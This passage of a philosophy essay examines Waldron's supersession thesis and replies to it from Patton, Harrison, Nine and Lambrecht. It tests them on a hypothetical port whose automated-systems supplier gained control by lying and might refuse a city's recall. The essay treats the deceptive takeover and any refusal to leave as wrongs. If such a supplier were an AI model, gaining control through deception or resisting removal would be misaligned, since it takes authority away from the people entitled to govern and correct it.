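Suppose the harbour's supplier won control by lying, and a million people now depend on food that only its systems can unload. Turning the systems off tomorrow could starve people who had no part in the lie. Under Waldron's reasoning, the systems could keep running for those people's sake, but this would not entitle the supplier to keep its profits, or to stay once someone else can do the work.

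An obvious objection is that this rewards people who make an injustice hard to undo. Waldron replies that his thesis gives nobody permission to start or continue one. While a taking is unjust, people should do everything they can to reverse it, and the chance that it will become just later is no reason to wait. But once circumstances have changed, he thinks it would be wrong to deter others by denying people what justice now requires. He compares this to hanging an innocent man to discourage crime. The comparison is convincing when the people who would suffer are F's infants, but much less so when the only loser would be a supplier that had to give up its profits.

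In *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, Patton argues that Waldron shows only that supersession can happen in certain limited circumstances, and doubts that colonisation in Australia meets them. Waldron acknowledged the general point from the beginning, and Christie, in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, quotes his remark that everything depends on which changes are "taken to be morally significant". In the harbour, a supplier might cite the port's doubled cargo as such a change, and the residents might reply that efficiency has no bearing on who should govern them.

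Harrison accepts that changed circumstances can defeat a claim to restitution, but argues that reparation is usually still owed. Even if returning land would leave its present occupants destitute, they could pay into a fund for the group that lost it, or the government could help that group buy land as it came up for sale. If everyone were too poor to pay anything, an apology would still be possible. Waldron had already written that compensation for the original injustice is a separate matter, and that apologies are due, so the two disagree less than Harrison suggests. Harrison mainly adds a way to spread redress over time. The supplier that lied could apologise and pay for training now, then leave when the new planners are ready, perhaps eight years later.

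Harrison also mentions the philosopher Cara Nine's distinction between returning land as property and returning authority over a territory, meaning the right to make and enforce its laws. Changed circumstances are less likely to rule out returning authority, because it need not deprive anyone of a home or a living, whereas returning property may require people to leave the land. This helps the harbour's residents, who mostly lost authority. The city could recover the final say over its port and still let the existing systems unload the ships, provided it had people who could judge what those systems were doing.

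This could reverse Harrison's conclusion. He holds that people are owed reparation only if a wrong injured them, whereas restitution requires only that they have a right to the thing. The residents could demand their authority back if someone had wrongfully taken it, but because they are now richer, they might struggle to show an injury that called for reparation.

In *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, Lambrecht (2025) argues that Harrison should not make reparation depend on injury at all. In an example Lambrecht takes from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, a man sneaks into a house while the owner is away and sleeps in the owner's bed. The owner never finds out and loses nothing, but the intruder has still wronged him. If the wrong itself creates the claim to redress, the residents' new wealth does not settle whether they are owed anything.

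Injury is an even worse basis for claims by later generations. Suppose a woman's parents met because both worked for the automated port. Without the handover she would never have been born, so she cannot say that it left her worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Bader solves it by comparing her life with one in which the same people exist but nobody commits the wrong. Lambrecht instead bases the claim on the wrong itself, and he allows that later wrongs connected with it may injure people now alive. A supplier that still refuses to return the port would be wronging her directly, even though she would not exist without the handover.

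All this assumes that somebody committed a wrong. As Waldron notes, people who deny that there was an injustice will say that "there is nothing to supersede". If the city validly sold its port, it would have no claim to get the port back, and so no claim that a later change of circumstances could supersede. Circumstances could still limit what the buyer may do. Before the drought, G owned its waterhole legitimately, but once the others dried up it had to share. In the same way, the port's rightful owner might have to unload food for a starving region. That duty would come from people's need for the food, not from any remaining claim to the port.

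While a mandate continues, there is also no wrong to supersede, because the supplier is running the port with the city's permission. If the supplier refuses to leave after a recall, that is a new wrong, and on Waldron's view people should try to reverse it at once.

Circumstances could still affect how quickly the city may act on its recall. If an immediate change would cut off medicine to a nearby island, the council might have to let the supplier stay until new planners could take over safely. Much like F at the waterhole, the supplier could stay for the islanders' sake, but it would have to leave once the city could supply them without it.
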